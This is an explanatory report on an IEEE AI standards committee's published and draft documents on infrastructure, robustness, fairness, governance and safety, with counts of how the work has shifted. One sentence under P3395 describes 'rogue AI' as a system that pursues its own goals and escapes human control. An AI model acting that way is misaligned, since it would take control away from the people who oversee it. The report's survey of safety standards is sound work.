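The first four documents deal with machine learning infrastructure. They cover how to train a model on data from several owners and how to measure the hardware and the resulting model.

The committee took over IEEE 3652.1, the guide to federated learning, from Learning Technology. The guide dates from 2020, so it can't be the committee's own work. In a typical federated system, each participant, such as a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the model to a coordinator, which combines them and sends out an improved model for the next round.

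IEEE 2830, from 2021, covers another solution to the same problem. The owners combine their data inside a "trusted execution environment", a sealed-off part of a computer's processor that protects data even from whoever runs the machine. The hospitals then have to trust the hardware, whereas in federated learning they have to trust that nobody can work out their records from the changes they send.

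The two documents from 2022 concern measurement. IEEE 2937 covers performance benchmarks for AI servers, which let a buyer compare machines from different makers on the same tasks. IEEE 2841 is a framework for evaluating deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. IEEE 3378, published in 2025, has almost the same title as IEEE 2841 but applies to large-scale models. The committee is now drafting related standards, including P3378.6 for models that write code and P3378.7 for models in the power industry.

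### What the trustworthiness documents ask for

The explainability guide, IEEE 2894, and the first robustness standard, IEEE 3129, both date from 2023. A second robustness standard, IEEE 3168, followed in 2024, then IEEE 3198 on fairness in 2025 and IEEE 2863 on organisational governance in 2026.

A robust system keeps working when its input is damaged or tampered with. IEEE 3129 covers robustness in image recognition, and IEEE 3168 covers it in services that process language. Testers usually run an image service on ordinary pictures, then on the same pictures with blur, noise or small changes designed to cause mistakes, and measure how far accuracy falls. A service that drops from 95% to 90% is more robust than one that drops from 97% to 60%, although the second is more accurate on the ordinary pictures. For a language service, testers might add spelling mistakes or swap words for synonyms.

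Fairness is harder to measure because it has several reasonable definitions. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another. One common measure is the difference between those approval rates, here 15 percentage points. Another is the difference in approval rates among only the applicants who would have repaid. The same model can pass on one measure and fail on the other, so an evaluator has to choose the groups and the measure before the result means anything.

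P3591 is a draft now at the invitation stage of its ballot. Under its scope, users map how a characteristic such as race or gender could affect an outcome, directly or through other variables. They use the map to choose which variables go into the model, then estimate how likely illegal discrimination is. The scope covers only legal compliance and excludes algorithms for removing bias from data.

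Unlike the robustness and fairness standards, which concern systems, IEEE 2863 concerns organisations. According to its abstract (IEEE, 2026), it sets out governance activities that an organisation "should follow" if it develops or uses AI, so it also covers a bank that buys all its AI from suppliers. Since IEEE 2863 is a recommended practice and the explainability document is a guide, only the robustness and fairness standards contain requirements that a product could fail to meet.

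### Drafts on safety and risk

Five unfinished projects come closest to what people usually mean by AI safety. Only one has got past drafting.

| Project | Subject | Type | Method | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3395 | Safeguards and controls for AI models | Standard | Individual | Drafting |
| P3396 | Defining and evaluating AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility | Recommended practice | Individual | Drafting |
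| P3462 | Child safety in generative models | Recommended practice | Individual | On RevCom's agenda for 22 September |
| P3511 | Risk management for generative AI | Standard | Entity | Drafting |
| P7018 | Security and trustworthiness of generative pretrained models | Standard | Individual | Drafting |

P3395 has the most ambitious scope. It lists "malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, and rogue AI's", which is unusual language for an engineering standard. Rogue AI usually means a system that pursues its own goals and escapes human control. The standard is supposed to contain a strategy for reducing these risks through "the behavior of AI models", which suits some of them better than others. A working group could require a model to refuse certain requests, but it is hard to see how a technical requirement could address a race between companies or countries, since that isn't a behaviour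 of any model.

P3396 is mainly about concepts. The Standards Board authorised it on 21 September 2023, according to IEEE SA, so it has used three of its four years without reaching a ballot. Jeanine DeFalco, the committee's vice-chair, chairs the working group and co-wrote *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard* (2025), a paper on the thinking behind the draft. The paper separates process risks, which come from how people build and run a system, from outcome risks, which come from what the system produces. A company that trained a medical chatbot on patients' records without permission would have a process problem. Even if the company had followed every procedure, the chatbot could still recommend a dangerous dose, which would be an outcome problem.

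P3511 and P7018 partly overlap with P3396. The Standards Board authorised P3511 on 11 December 2024, according to IEEE SA's *Standard for Risk Management Guidelines for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It covers how an organisation defines, evaluates and treats the risks of generative AI. P7018 is more technical and covers security risks, privacy leaks and measures such as transparency and explainability. A company that builds a generative model could eventually face three IEEE documents from the same committee on the model's risks, and nothing in the scopes explains how they fit together.

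P3462 is the most specific of the five and the closest to completion. It recommends safeguards against child sexual abuse at each stage of a generative model's life, for both open and closed models. Thorn's *Safety by Design One Year of Progress* says the child-protection organisation led the effort to set up the working group in 2024. The Standards Board authorised the project on 21 March that year, according to IEEE SA.

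The working group had earlier work to draw on. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) divides its recommended measures into the same three stages as the scope of P3462: develop, deploy and maintain. Its cover names Thorn, the group All Tech Is Human and seven companies, including Hugging Face, Stability AI and Amazon's AWS AI. Amazon is one of the large American developers missing from the committee's membership lists, but the ideas of such a company could still reach a committee document this way without its staff joining.

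The P3462 group voted in September 2025 to send its draft to ballot. A year later, Draft 2 was on IEEE SA's *RevCom Agenda* (2026) for 22 September, and the Standards Board was due to meet three days later, according to IEEE SA (2026). IEEE SA's approval notices run only to 17 September, so they don't show the outcome. In October the project page still gave the September agenda as the status. P3378.7, the power industry draft, was on the same agenda and has since moved to the one for 21 October. P3462 has not, so RevCom probably didn't postpone it by a month, but this doesn't show whether RevCom recommended approval.

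### Has the work moved towards trustworthiness?

The committee's first four documents are about infrastructure, and documents on robustness, explainability and fairness followed over the next few years. The full list of titles doesn't show a lasting shift from infrastructure to these later subjects.

The table below sorts every title by the same rule. A title counts as trustworthiness if its subject is the robustness, explainability, transparency, fairness, privacy, security, safety, ethics or responsible governance of AI, or the risks AI creates. If not, it counts as industry when it names a field where people will use the AI, such as finance or electric power. Everything else is general technology, which includes infrastructure, evaluation methods and language models not tied to a particular field.

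| | Trustworthiness | Industry | General technology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published 2020–2022 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Published 2023–2024 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Published 2025–2026 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Active, October 2026 | 12 | 28 | 33 | 73 |

Nearly all of the documents the committee published in 2023 and 2024 were about trustworthiness, compared with two of the 16 published since. About a sixth of the active projects are on the subject. The Standards Board authorised 24 projects in the year to September 2026, and judging by their titles, none is about trustworthiness.

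Some of these classifications are debatable. Three of the documents from 2023 and 2024 are about federated learning or privacy-preserving computing, and could equally be classed as infrastructure. Three later ones could count as trustworthiness: IEEE 2874, on the governance of a "spatial web"; IEEE 3350, on whether medical imaging models generalise; and IEEE 7015, on AI literacy. With all six moved, the trustworthiness share still falls, from five of nine to five of 16, though the numbers are small.

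The trustworthiness work started no later than the infrastructure work. The committee's first meeting dealt with the explainability guide, P2986 on privacy and security, and four education projects on data governance and ethical AI. IEEE 2863 has a lower number than any of the projects known to have started in late 2020, so it is probably at least as old, although it wasn't finished until 2026. The burst in 2023 and 2024 may reflect when working groups finished more than any decision by the committee to change direction.

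The clearer change is towards large models and agents. No title before 2025 mentions language models, other large models or agents, but five of the 16 since then do. Of the 73 active projects, 31 name large or generative models, the content they produce, or agents. Many of these are also industry projects, including separate drafts on language models for cars, smart homes and cybersecurity.

Electric power has the most active projects of any industry, with eight, all of them entity projects. Nearly half of the 48 entity projects are about a particular industry. Four of them are about trustworthiness, compared with eight of the 25 individual projects. Companies that pay to take part may prefer standards for products they sell or buy, though the choice of method alone doesn't prove that.

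A project can include safety requirements that its title doesn't mention. P4502, for a device that treats sleep apnoea by moving the jaw automatically, includes mandatory control limits and fail-safe mechanisms. P3423 covers the safety and explainability of self-driving algorithms. Counting only the titles that mention trustworthiness therefore understates how much of the committee's work involves it, especially in recent industry projects.

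General AI projects are also going to another part of IEEE, the Society on Social Implications of Technology. According to IEEE SA, in December 2025 the society received a project on AI systems that affect children, followed by one on the safety of conversational AI in February 2026 and P7022, on trustworthy generative and agentic AI in companies, in March. P7022 would fit comfortably in the AI committee's scope. IEEE's *PARs Under Development* does list the P7999 series, on ethics oversight, as joint work between the two bodies, though.

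The committee has chosen seven leading projects. On its page, the IEEE Computer Society labels three of them "architecture", two "policy" (organisational governance and P3396), one "evaluation" and one "semantics".

### Certification, regulation and procurement

The number of documents measures only the committee's output. Better evidence that a document is used would be a regulator citing it, a buyer requiring it in a contract, or a certification scheme testing against it.

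Several drafts are intended for uses of this kind. P7999.1 would set criteria for certifying people who oversee AI ethics in an organisation, and P7999.2 would do the same for organisations, with elements an auditor can check. P3378.7 is meant to help regulators and evaluation bodies assess models in the power industry. P3796, on cameras that inspect household appliances in factories, is a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, which should make it easy to write into a purchase contract. So far these are only plans described in scope statements, and someone would still have to set up the certification schemes.

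IEEE 3119, a 2025 standard on procuring AI and automated decision systems, is the IEEE document most directly relevant to public bodies and companies that buy AI. It belongs to the Society on Social Implications of Technology, not this committee.

Catalogues also list the committee's work. The AI Standards Hub's entry for P3396, *Recommended Practice for Defining and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk, Safety, Trustworthiness*, gives the project's scope and stage of development. The entry helps people find the project, but it isn't evidence of adoption.
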